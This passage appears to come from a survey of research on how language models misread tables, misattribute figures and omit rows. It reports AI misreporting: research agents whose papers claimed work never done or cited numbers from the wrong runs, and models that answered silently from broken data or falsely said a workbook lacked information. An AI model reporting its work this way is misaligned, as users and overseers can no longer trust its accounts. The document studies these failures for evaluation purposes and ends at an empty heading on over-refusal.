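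Stronger models make the same kind of error. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of table understanding, drew on outputs from models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that in many lookup errors, the value came from the right column but the wrong row.

A model may also misread a table because it relies on its own earlier text. In one example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to count first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 rows, dropping one from a run of seven first places, and got 16 instead of 17. It then went over the rows again, numbering them from 0 instead of 1, and dropped the same row each time. A person who saw the model check its work three times would probably trust the answer more, although the later checks added nothing. In preliminary tests, the model made fewer errors when the researchers increased its attention to the table just before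 it cited a value, but they didn't test this at scale.

The third explanation concerns the digits. In many collections of real numbers, small leading digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. The probability that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found the same skew in a large public collection of training text and asked whether models pick it up. They gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. For Mistral-7B, the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer followed Benford's law closely.

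The bias can affect copying as well as arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to double the last number in a list that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, and it took 1.81 as the last number. When the list ended in 1.05 instead, it chose the correct number. Another model copied an equation from the question but wrote 14110 instead of 14100. If this explanation is right, a model that misreads the 60 in order 6 is slightly more likely to turn it into 50 than into 70.

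Shao and colleagues tested whether the bias causes errors by switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1. The models then wrote fewer 1s, and some wrong answers became right. On linear equations, the change corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must have turned more than 4% from right to wrong. Across models and tasks, the net effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.42 points to a gain of 1.34. Digit bias seems real in models of this size (7 to 9 billion parameters), but it probably explains only a small share of their errors. The experiments also didn't use tables.

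### Fine-tuning and invented amounts

Companies often fine-tune a small model for their field, training it further on examples of the work they want. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how this affects the figures a model reports. They made two main variants of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, one trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing and the other on those examples plus 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. Each model then summarized 240 short financial texts.

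Their definition of a hallucination is any value or claim in the summary that isn't traceable to the input, so they mostly counted unsupported figures, not misreadings. They distinguish three levels by how hard the problem is to detect:

| Level | Example | How to find it | Original model | Financial writing | With calculations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | search for currency amounts | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
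| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | compare numbers with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | understand the claim | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The percentages need some care because the detector produced both false positives and false negatives. In the detailed counts, the original model has 15 overt cases out of 240 (6.3%), but Li and Liu attribute 14 of them to the detector flagging amounts the model had copied faithfully. Most of the model's 17.9% at the covert-implicit level came from accurate paraphrases. The detector also missed nearly half of the covert cases that human annotators had agreed on.

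The large difference in overt cases remains despite these problems. Half of the inputs contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries was unsupported. The original model included a sum of money in 1 of its 120 summaries of these inputs, the variant trained on financial writing in 116, and the variant with calculations in 108. Another 80 inputs were small tables of figures, the closest match to the orders table. The original model had no overt cases on these tables, while the two variants had them in 59% and 95% of summaries.

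The fine-tuned models had apparently learned what a financial summary looks like and filled in the usual parts. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first variant's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second variant's. One input stated only that data center revenue had grown 142%. The original model repeated that figure, but the first variant reported revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13%.

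Training on calculations taught the model some arithmetic. A model trained only on the calculations got 32% of 50 test problems right to within 1%, while the original got none. But the training never showed the model when to leave a number out. The extra examples alone don't explain the higher rate of invention, because a variant trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing had a lower rate of overt invention, 64.6%. The comparison is imperfect because this variant often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room to invent anything.

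Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, found a similar decline in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its descriptions of table cells were faithful in 47% of 30 hand-checked cases before fine-tuning and 27% after. With only 30 cases, the drop could be chance, though an automatic measure of faithfulness also fell significantly in one of the settings they tested. Both results come from light training of small models, so they don't show that fine-tuning always reduces faithfulness. Training examples that reward leaving a figure out might have the opposite effect.

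### How far the rates carry over

Most of these models are small or old, so their rates are a poor guide to what a current assistant does. *SleuthBench* tests Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cites work from 2024 for its claim that models alone are unreliable at looking up cells.

Newer evidence on plain copying is much more favorable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes software that collects published results from the tables in research papers. To validate it, the researchers had six open models extract the numbers from ten papers and compared the models in pairs. After excluding one dataset that had problems with units, they found that 30 of 16,298 comparisons (0.18%) differed by more than rounding. If each difference was an error by one of the two models, a model got about 0.09% of values wrong, and a table of 100 values would contain at least one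 error about 9% of the time. These comparisons can't detect errors that all the models share, but the software's output also matched human annotations for ten papers with 99.2% precision, meaning that almost everything it extracted was correct.

One of the six was Llama 3.3 70B, the model that restored only 37% of the hidden figures in annual reports. Copying a whole table into a fixed format is much easier than finding one cell among 19 tables and writing it with the right scale. Error rates per value are also lower than rates per response. With 20 values in each response, an error rate of 0.75% per value would produce Qwen3-8B's 14% per response.

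None of these studies measures how often the strongest closed models of late 2026 misread long tables in text. *WildTableBench* (2026) tested newer models on 2,489 single-cell lookups and found that accuracy depended on where the cell was, but it used images of spreadsheets, which also require the model to recognize characters. Garre and colleagues report scores below 40% for whole workbooks, but those scores reflect omission and other failures as well as misreading. The closest guide is the 2025 results on annual reports, where the three strongest models got 3% to 9% of direct lookups wrong, and current models probably do better.

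The six models in the leaderboard study disagreed mainly about which rows to include. In one table of 26 methods, every number they extracted was correct, but three models left out nine methods, apparently treating those as minor variants.

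## Real numbers given the wrong meaning

An assistant can include every row, calculate correctly and still mislead the reader about what a number counts. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly simplified example from a real session with Google's Gemini app. The user uploaded records of visits to an online shop and asked where international shoppers on phones were running into trouble. Gemini wrote and ran Python code and picked out South Africa. It reported that the main drop-off came between placing an item in the cart and starting checkout, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions."

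The code had found that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors added an item to the cart and 36% reached checkout. The difference is 31.3 points, so the subtraction is right. For every 1,000 visitors, the figures are:

| | Visitors | Share of all visitors | Share of those who added an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an item | 673 | 67.3% | 100% |
| Reached checkout | 360 | 36.0% | 53.5% |
| Left in between | 313 | 31.3% | 46.5% |

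The 31.3% is a share of all visitors. But the sentence has just mentioned people with an item in the cart, so a reader will probably take "users" to mean them and conclude that fewer than a third gave up, when nearly half did. Common practice encourages this reading. In an example from Google's *Purchase journey report*, a help page for its web analytics service, 200 users begin a session and 140 of them go on to view a product. The abandonment rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, which is a share of only the users who reached that step. Calculated the same way, the rate for the cart is 46.5%.

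Calling this the "main" drop-off is also confusing, because a larger share of all visitors left before adding anything (32.7%) than between cart and checkout (31.3%). The cart step is worse only as a share of the people who reached it. A clearer sentence would be "Of every 100 visitors, 67 added an item, and 31 of those left before checkout."

### Denominators, periods, units and populations

A wrong denominator is one form of misattribution. The same thing happens with periods, units and populations, and the orders table can produce all four:

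| What is wrong | Statement | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "Customers returned 12.5% of November orders" | Refunds as a share of November revenue ($20,000 of $160,000). One order in four was a refund |
| Period | "November revenue net of refunds was $180,000" | The total for October and November |
| Unit | "November revenue net of refunds was $140" | The right number, but the column is in thousands |
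| Population | "North took in $140,000 net in November" | The figure for the whole company. North took in $50,000 |

When a column is missing, a model can use the wrong one as a denominator. In one case from *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the data lacked the target needed to calculate a completion rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the "Submitted Count" column as the target and reported completion rates anyway. A figure can also be attributed to the wrong population when code leaves out a filter. To test readers, Law and colleagues planted the claim that email brought in 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, when 45% was the share for all ages.

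Periods cause trouble even when the data is clean. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, gave agents direct access to a financial database and 500 questions, each with a single number as the answer. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, got 90.8% right. Of its 46 errors, 29 came from confusing periods and 9 from choosing the wrong data series. Companies name their financial years differently, so a year ending in March 2025 may be fiscal 2024 at one company and fiscal 2025 at another. (Kim and Huang work for the company that sells the database, and the model is now about a year old.)

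Among small models, unit errors are more common. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models for numbers from US company filings. Each answer had to include a page number and an exact quote containing the number, and a program checked that the quote was on that page. Even so, 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and 30% gave a number from another period or column of the correct line. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, for example, Qwen3.5-9B chose the wrong one of four figures on the line, giving −2,874 (in millions) instead of 3,145, which was in the next column.

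Giving the models a second try after a failed check never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it clearly increased that number. A model can pass the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Letting the models reason at length worked better. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, it reduced the wrong answers that passed from 110 to 61 per 1,000 answers.

### Vague labels in the data

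Models sometimes give a real number the wrong meaning because its label in the data is vague. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked models about Indian mutual funds and sometimes supplied only one record with a vague field name. One question was how much net new money had flowed into equity funds. The record's only number, labelled "growth", was the month's change in assets, which included market movements. GPT-4.1 reported it as a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), 2.9 times the true amount.

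Errors like this can reverse a conclusion. All nine answers to another question included the claim that a category of funds had beaten the stock market, based on its return of 8.2% against the index's 7.6%. But that index excluded dividends. The version with dividends, which India's regulator requires for such comparisons, had returned 8.9%.

Three models, two of them from 2025, gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when they had only a vague record, and 7 when they had every candidate figure with a clear label. The labels don't explain the whole difference, because the labeled records also included the right figure. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, gave 38 wrong answers with vague records and mostly pointed out the gap or asked what the user meant.

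These errors are also hard to catch, since the number in the answer matches the number in the data. As a judge with access to the data, GPT-6.1 Sol identified 23 of 44 mislabeled figures. It identified 40 when it also had a short dictionary explaining what each field measured. Yadav and colleagues designed their questions to show how such errors arise, so their error rates don't measure how often users encounter them.

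### Misattributed numbers in agents' papers

A benchmark of AI research agents gives a better idea of how much misattribution contributes to wrong numbers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, running the experiments themselves. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 resulting papers four times, and 114 failed the integrity check. According to Lee and colleagues, they failed mostly because they claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

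Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back through all 540 judgments. The judge had found an integrity failure in 450, incomplete work in 86 and work that fell short of the scientist's standard in 4. Papers failed 52% of the judge's criteria on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers traced back to recorded output, but only 1% of those on writing results directly into the code. Typically, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when there had been nine. Cases like these fit both descriptions of the failures, because the tenth repetition never happened, but claiming it also looks like a careless write-up.

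The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand:

| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | The agent's files give this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic |
| Not found | 6 | Nothing in the files supports the value |
| Not a claim | 45 | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake |

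Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were somewhere in the agent's files. The sample over-represented numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and weighting to correct for this lowers the share to 81%.

Many of the 47 gave a real number the wrong meaning. One paper reported 0.045 as the error of its new method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its method, but that score belonged to the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. In other cases, an agent presented the result of a single run as an average over several.

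### Why finding the number proves little

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. In the two labeled samples, this test accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, most of which were misattributed. A misattributed number almost always passes because it appears somewhere in the files. For example, refunds in North came to $20,000 in the orders table. If a model reports $30,000, a search will find 30 twice in the revenue column, both times for South.

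A reported number can also match one in the agent's files by coincidence. The files can hold thousands of numbers, and rounding makes matches more likely, since a reported 0.87 matches anything from 0.865 to 0.875. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of these still matched a number in the files.

That result makes the four-in-five finding weaker evidence than it looks. If most wrong values appear somewhere in the files anyway, an agent that invented its numbers could produce a similar match rate. One of the "wrong source" numbers, a multiplier of 1.57, matched only a line recording how long a step had taken. However, the altered values were close to real ones, so purely invented numbers might match less often. The recurring patterns are better evidence of misattribution, because chance is an unlikely explanation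 when the baseline's exact score appears under the new method's name.

### Checking the context as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker to test whether a number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It involves no language model and works in five steps:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with its context. In running text the context is the surrounding 160 characters. In a table it is the row label, column header and caption.
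2. It lists every number in the result files, again with its context, such as a column header or the rest of a log line. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It looks for entries that round to the reported number. If the number has d decimal places, an entry can differ from it by at most ½ × 10^(−d). Long lists of raw data don't count.
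4. It scores how well the words around the number match the words attached to each entry, and keeps the best score. The minimum is 0.12.
5. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set attached to an entry, the score in step 4 is

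|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share. The denominator grows with the number of different words in each set, so a long, generic entry can't score well just by containing many words. If a claim has the words "November", "net", "revenue" and "North", and a four-word entry has all of these except "net", the score is 3 / (√4 × √4) = 0.75. The minimum is set so low because real sentences contain many words that appear in no file.

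Comparing the match with the decoys shows whether it is meaningful. In a file with many similar results and names, a wrong value may fit the context as well as the right one, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the value is correct.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. The best match for the 0.1000 discussed earlier scored 0.11, just below the minimum.

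Steps 4 and 5 guard against different errors. Adding the context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys didn't raise that share further, but cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

### What the checker found

The annotators had judged 78 of the checker's 85 certified numbers (92%) to be traceable. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, the count was 27 of 29. The paper therefore probably describes a certified number correctly, although the experiment behind it may still be flawed.

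However, the checker certified only 23% of the numbers reported as results. The other 77% are not necessarily wrong. In the set-aside papers, the annotators judged 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would reject more good numbers than bad ones. Some had failed because the sentence contained several results, which diluted the match between contexts. In other cases, a log line or an entry with a generic name scored higher than the right one.

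The researchers also tried a language model as a verifier. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions, context and candidate entries that the annotators had seen, and compared the methods on 129 numbers, 94 of them traceable:

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of those, traceable | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
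| Both | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude and the checker look equally precise, but Claude accepted far more numbers, including more unsupported ones. Across the full labeled sample, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

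They also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Surprisingly, it certified just 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, even though the judge had rated that agent's papers highly for integrity. The researchers hypothesize that the judge, which applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, looked at the main results and missed the rest. Verdicts also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

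All of this comes from one benchmark in the computational sciences. The labeled sample is small, and both annotators belonged to the research team. When one of them relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels, 15 of the new labels matched.

The checker would also need changes before it could handle business tables. It skips whole numbers, so it would ignore a figure like $140,000. It also looks for values that a program has already saved, and no cell in the orders table contains 140, so someone would first have to store the sum under a descriptive name. Even then, the checker would miss some misleading labels. If Gemini's code had saved 31.3 as "cart_abandonment_rate", the name would match the sentence about the shopping cart, but the reader would still have the wrong denominator.

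### "Most" and "nearly half"

Assistants often describe quantities in words, and these descriptions also need a denominator. For example, "nearly half of shoppers left before checkout" is true of people who had added an item to their cart, but among all visitors the share was nearly two-thirds (64%), because many left without adding anything.

Words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most" are called quantifiers, and each states a relation between two sets. One set, R, contains the things that the statement is about, and the other, S, contains the things with a certain property. "All" means that every member of R is in S, "some" that at least one is, and "no" that none are. "Most" is usually taken to mean more than half:

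|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

Whether a claim about "most" is true depends on which group is the denominator. In the orders table, "Most North orders came in November" is true because two of the three North orders did, but "Most November orders came from North" is false because only two of the four November orders did. The unit matters too. South accounted for most of the money refunded ($30,000 of $50,000) but only one of the two refunds.

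Because these definitions are exact, a program can test the statements. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had GPT-5.5 invent 100 tables on subjects such as health care and retail, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open models then wrote 20 statements about each table, such as that most people over 70 are self-employed or retired. Each model also wrote a Python function to test each of its own statements. At this stage it could see the column names but not the values, so that it couldn't fit the code to a particular answer. A program then ran the functions on the tables.

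By this test, 48.7% of statements from Llama 3.1 8B were true, compared with 71.3% from Llama 3.1 70B, 87.3% from gpt-oss-20b and 93.8% from gpt-oss-120b. Nearly all the statements referred only to things in the table, so most of the false ones misdescribed real columns and values.

The code could be wrong too, so the researchers checked the statements for 30 tables per model by hand:

| Model | True according to the code | True according to people | Agreement |
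|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Overall, the code and the people agreed on 91.2% of statements. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code rejected a true statement. Some functions treated "most" as "all", so they rejected a statement because of a single exception. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one was true. As with the checker for research papers, a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one.

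The best model, gpt-oss-120b, got 96.5% of its statements right. If its errors are independent, about half of its lists of 20 statements will contain at least one error. Newer models may do better, but real tables are larger and messier than the ones tested. The comparison between models is rough, because each model checked its own work and the process failed on 5 to 22 of the 100 tables, depending on the model.

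Eida and colleagues tested statements with sharp boundaries, which "nearly half" lacks. Testing it would require choosing a range, perhaps 45% to 50%, and people would disagree about where it should start. A statement can also pass the test but mislead. "Some November orders were paid" is true of the orders table, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that three of the four were. Writing "three of the four November orders were paid" avoids both problems and gives the denominator.

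## Missing rows and questions the data cannot answer

Suppose the manager asks which November orders were paid, and the assistant answers "orders 3 and 5". Both orders are from November and both are paid, but the answer leaves out order 6, the largest of the three. Checking the listed rows will not reveal the omission.

Precision is the share of the listed items that belong in the answer, and recall is the share of the items that belong in the answer that it lists. If three items belong and the answer lists only two of them, its precision is 2 out of 2 and its recall is 2 out of 3. Recall usually takes much more work to check. If an answer lists 20 rows from a file of 5,000, a reader can check precision by looking at those 20 rows, but has to look at the other 4,980 to check recall.

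An omission is even harder to notice in a total than in a list, because "$80,000" doesn't show which orders went into it. Models sometimes drop a row even from a 20-row table, and a citation helps only if it covers the rows the model searched as well as the ones it used. Knowing the number of items can also help. If the manager knows that November had four orders and the answer mentions two paid and one refunded, the manager can tell that one is missing. But people often ask an assistant because they don't know how many items to expect.

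### Every item and nothing else

*GDP.xlsx*, the workbook benchmark by Garre and colleagues, grades answers on both precision and recall. Professionals in 13 fields wrote its 70 requests, each of which comes with an Excel workbook or CSV file. The median file has about 3,600 filled cells, and 58 of the requests don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent has to work out where to look. The agent can use Python and other spreadsheet software for up to an hour, and is graded only on its final message.

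The requests come with 791 criteria. Of these, 97 are completeness criteria, which require every item in a set, and 72 are exclusivity criteria, which forbid any item outside it. Both kinds appear in 39 of the tasks, so an agent can't pass those tasks by listing everything that might qualify, or only the items it is sure of. Another 124 criteria apply only to what the answer includes, so a missing item is treated separately from a wrong detail. For example, if the answer names a tenancy, it must describe that tenancy correctly.

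Averaging over the criteria would be misleading, because an agent that wrote nothing would meet 263 of the 791, or a third. It would meet these because it would avoid nearly all the errors that the criteria name and would include no items to describe wrongly. If a task requires meeting all its criteria, the same agent would pass no task, because each has at least one criterion that an empty answer fails.

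When the benchmark launched on September 30, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. None of the other 17 configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) had a pass rate above 25%, and the median was 19.3%. With only 70 tasks, the standard error of the top score could be as high as 5.8 points, so a different set of tasks might have changed the order of the top three. These scores may also become outdated quickly, since Gemini 4 Argon was 28 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

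### Four failed attempts

One request, about a portfolio of rented property, was for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a clause that lets someone end a lease early. Nine tenancies belonged in the table because they met at least one of the two conditions. The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts ending and correctly converted every rental value to dollars. It missed the three that qualified only because the tenant had a break clause. Those clauses were on a separate tab, BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them.

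The answer's precision was 6 out of 6 and its recall was 6 out of 9. A property manager who checked the table line by line would have approved it and might have been surprised when one of the three omitted tenants left.

Garre and colleagues analyzed three more failures:

- **Codes for a health study.** A user wanted the codes of the form fields that record patients who are housebound or have arthritis. GPT 6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes and both arthritis fields, all with correct values. It also didn't mention that the study's baseline form has no arthritis field, which anyone hoping to compare patients over time would need to know.
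- **A cabinet number.** A user asked for the number of a power cabinet and remembered that it started with "+MDY". Gemini 3.8 Flash gave +MDY80UC001, which was in a list of signals. The right cabinet was +MDY50UC017, and its label appeared only in a diagram pasted onto another sheet. The user's hint fitted both.
- **Product certifications.** A product with a pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. GPT 6 Astra recommended two products and stated that the workbook didn't identify who handled pending certifications. Another tab did, and it showed that only one of the products was cleared.

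The third error is particularly awkward for the reader because "The workbook does not say" sounds like an honest admission of a limit, which people want from an assistant, but it was false. Confirming that something is absent takes the same search as confirming that a list is complete.

A few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and image in a workbook, so an agent that can view images could have found all this evidence. But agents often load a spreadsheet as a data frame, a table in memory that keeps the values and drops the comments, colors and drawings. If the company had marked a canceled order by striking it through, an agent working from a data frame would still count it.

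These four attempts are illustrations, not a random sample, so they don't show what share of all failures were omissions.

### What the pass rate can tell a user

Muse Spark's attempt failed because its rent table covered only six of the nine tenancies, though every figure in the table may have been correct. The pass rate is roughly the share of answers that a professional could use without redoing the work, and a table with missing rows doesn't meet that standard. Many criteria don't concern figures. Some require the answer to name the right sheet, for instance, or to point out that a field doesn't exist.

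The choice of tasks also pushes the scores down. Each author started from a workflow in which a leading model had already failed, then wrote a new request and prepared a file for it. A routine question like November revenue net of refunds would probably not have qualified. The benchmark is good evidence that the best models still fail on difficult tasks of this kind, but it can't measure how often they fail on ordinary spreadsheets. The selection may also have lowered scores most for the model families the authors had been using, if newer versions share the older ones' weaknesses.

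### Breaking the path from question to answer

In 14 of the 70 tasks, the request contains a wrong figure or the file can't answer part of it, and the right response is to point out the problem. Shi and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *TrustDABench*, published in August 2026.

Their starting point is the evidence path, the chain of steps that leads from a question through the data to an answer. For each step k, let F_k be 1 if the data needed there is accurate, sufficient and consistent, and 0 otherwise. Let R_k be 1 if the model can take the step correctly. A supported answer to a question with K steps is possible only if

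F₁R₁ × F₂R₂ × … × F_K R_K = 1

The product is zero if any of its factors is zero. If an R value is zero, the data is fine and a better model could succeed, but no model can reach a supported answer if an F value is zero. In that case, the model should say what is missing or ask about it.

The researchers started with answerable questions and changed the files in two ways. In 1,205 cases they broke the path to the answer, and in the other 1,135 they rearranged the data but kept the answer the same. Language models chose, made and checked the changes. Ten experts then reviewed the results and rejected about 14%.

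There are seven ways of breaking the path:

| What is wrong | Example with the orders table | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A needed column is missing | There is no status column, so refunds are invisible | 396 |
| Needed values are blank | Order 6 has no revenue | 282 |
| Two different columns have the same header | Revenue before and after tax are both called "revenue" | 208 |
| Two records contradict each other | Order 6 appears twice, with different revenue | 148 |
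| Data for a later step is missing | The question asks for the profit margin of the region with the most revenue, and there are no costs | 121 |
| A needed file is missing | Refunds are in a second file that nobody supplied | 32 |
| The layout that gave values their meaning is missing | October and November had separate sheets, and someone merged them without adding a month column | 18 |

The twelve ways of rearranging the data test whether a model can still find the path:

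- Five leave the overall structure alone. They reorder the rows, reorder the columns, replace a header with a synonym, write values in another form or convert the units.
- Four reorganize the table. They turn columns into rows or the reverse, split one file into several linked ones, stack the headers in levels or move data between sheets.
- Three add distractions, which are a column with a similar name, a group of related columns, or rows that aren't real records.

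The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 9.1% of its correct answers turning wrong. The other seven models ranged from 10.6% to 37.0%. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, but the type of change clearly mattered, and extra rows caused the most failures for every model. In the orders table, an extra row might be labeled "November total" and contain 160, so a sum that included it would count November twice.

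### How often models refuse

For the broken cases, a judge model compared each response with the actual reason the question had no answer. A full refusal scored 1. It had to decline or ask for clarification, give the right reason and offer no concrete result. A partial refusal, which noticed the problem but gave a speculative or substitute answer anyway, scored 0.5. Anything else scored 0, including a refusal for the wrong reason. The final score is the average:

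score = (full refusals + ½ × partial refusals) ÷ all responses

GPT-5.5 had the best result, with an average score of 24.21% across the two source datasets. It scored 25.2% on one and 23.2% on the other, where it fully refused 13.0% of the time and partially refused 20.5%. About two-thirds of its responses contained no valid refusal. The other seven models averaged between 6.0% and 14.9%.

In about three-quarters of the cases without a valid refusal on one dataset, the model answered without warning the reader. Some of the answers were far off. In one case, the researchers deleted the column of total scores from a file of staff evaluations. A Gemini 3 model averaged four other scores instead, because they seemed to be on the same scale, and reported that 16% of staff were high performers. Another case built on the same file shows that the real figure was at least 58%. A different task was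 to count the people who appeared on both of two lists, but one list was missing. Qwen3.6-27B noticed that the file was missing and answered "0", while the answer with both lists was 30.

Newer models may do better. Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the leaders on *GDP.xlsx* are at least one version newer. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly pointed out the gaps in Yadav and colleagues' vaguely labeled fund records. Telling the models about possible problems with the data raised their scores, especially for the stronger ones, but they stayed low.

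### When order 6 appears twice

Suppose the orders file has two rows for order 6. Both record a paid November order in the South, but one gives revenue of 60 and the other 90. November revenue net of refunds is $140,000 if the first row is right and $170,000 if the second is. The SQL query from the first section would add both rows and return 230, which is wrong in either case.

Shi and colleagues report a nearly identical case. A quality ledger for kitchen range hoods listed 43 units of one model. The researchers added a second record with the same barcodes but a quantity of 25, so the total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record was right. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the whole column, including both records, and answered 1,176.

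Models almost never refused to answer when the data was contradictory. They scored 0.46% on the two kinds of conflict, compared with 16.49% on missing data. With 356 conflict cases and eight models, 0.46% corresponds to about 13 full refusals in 2,848 responses.

A likely reason is that a conflict doesn't interrupt the calculation. Code that refers to a missing column stops with an error, which forces the model to deal with the problem, but code that adds a duplicate row runs normally. A blank value is an intermediate case. SQL skips blanks in a sum, so a file without revenue for order 6 would give 80 without an error. The scores fit this explanation, since they are highest for missing columns, lower for missing values and lowest for conflicts. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that once a model finds a calculation that runs, it tends to carry on without checking whether the data supports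 it.

Some models noticed a conflict in the data and went on anyway. GPT-5.5 found two columns named "Total Score" and worked out that they differed in 399 rows. The software that loaded the file had added ".1" to the second name only to tell them apart, but the model chose the column without the suffix as though the suffix showed which one to use. The share of staff counted as high performers was 58% using one column and 70% using the other, but the answer gave only the 58% figure.

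This gap between noticing a problem and raising it also appears outside work with tables. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing inputs instead of asking for them.

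*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) tests whether a model has trouble finding bad values or deciding what to do about them. It gives the model the same task with the raw table, the table with the bad values marked, or a repaired table. If the markings help, the model had trouble finding the errors. If only the repaired table helps, the model had trouble deciding what to do about them.

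### What a good response looks like

People can reasonably disagree about the best response to bad data. In the version with marked values, the instructions tell the model to correct a marked value if the table supports a replacement and otherwise to leave out its row. If someone had marked both rows for order 6, a model following those instructions would report $80,000. *TrustDABench* would count this as a failure, or at best a partial refusal.

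The scoring may also be too strict on helpful answers. An answer such as "Net revenue was $140,000 or $170,000, depending on which entry for order 6 is right" gives the manager everything the data can establish, and is probably more useful than a bare request for clarification. But the judge might give it only half a point because it contains concrete results. The same may be true when a conflict is small. In another case, GLM-5.2 fitted trend lines to 856 rows of measurements, two of which contradicted each other. A careful analyst might have run the calculation both ways and reported whether the choice mattered.

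These disagreements don't excuse most of the failures. A response that gave both totals would have earned at least partial credit, so a model that always gave both would have scored at least 50% on conflicts. The actual score was below 1%. Leaving out order 6 can also be honest if the answer includes a note about the omission, but "$230,000" with no comment hides the problem.

### The cost of refusing too often

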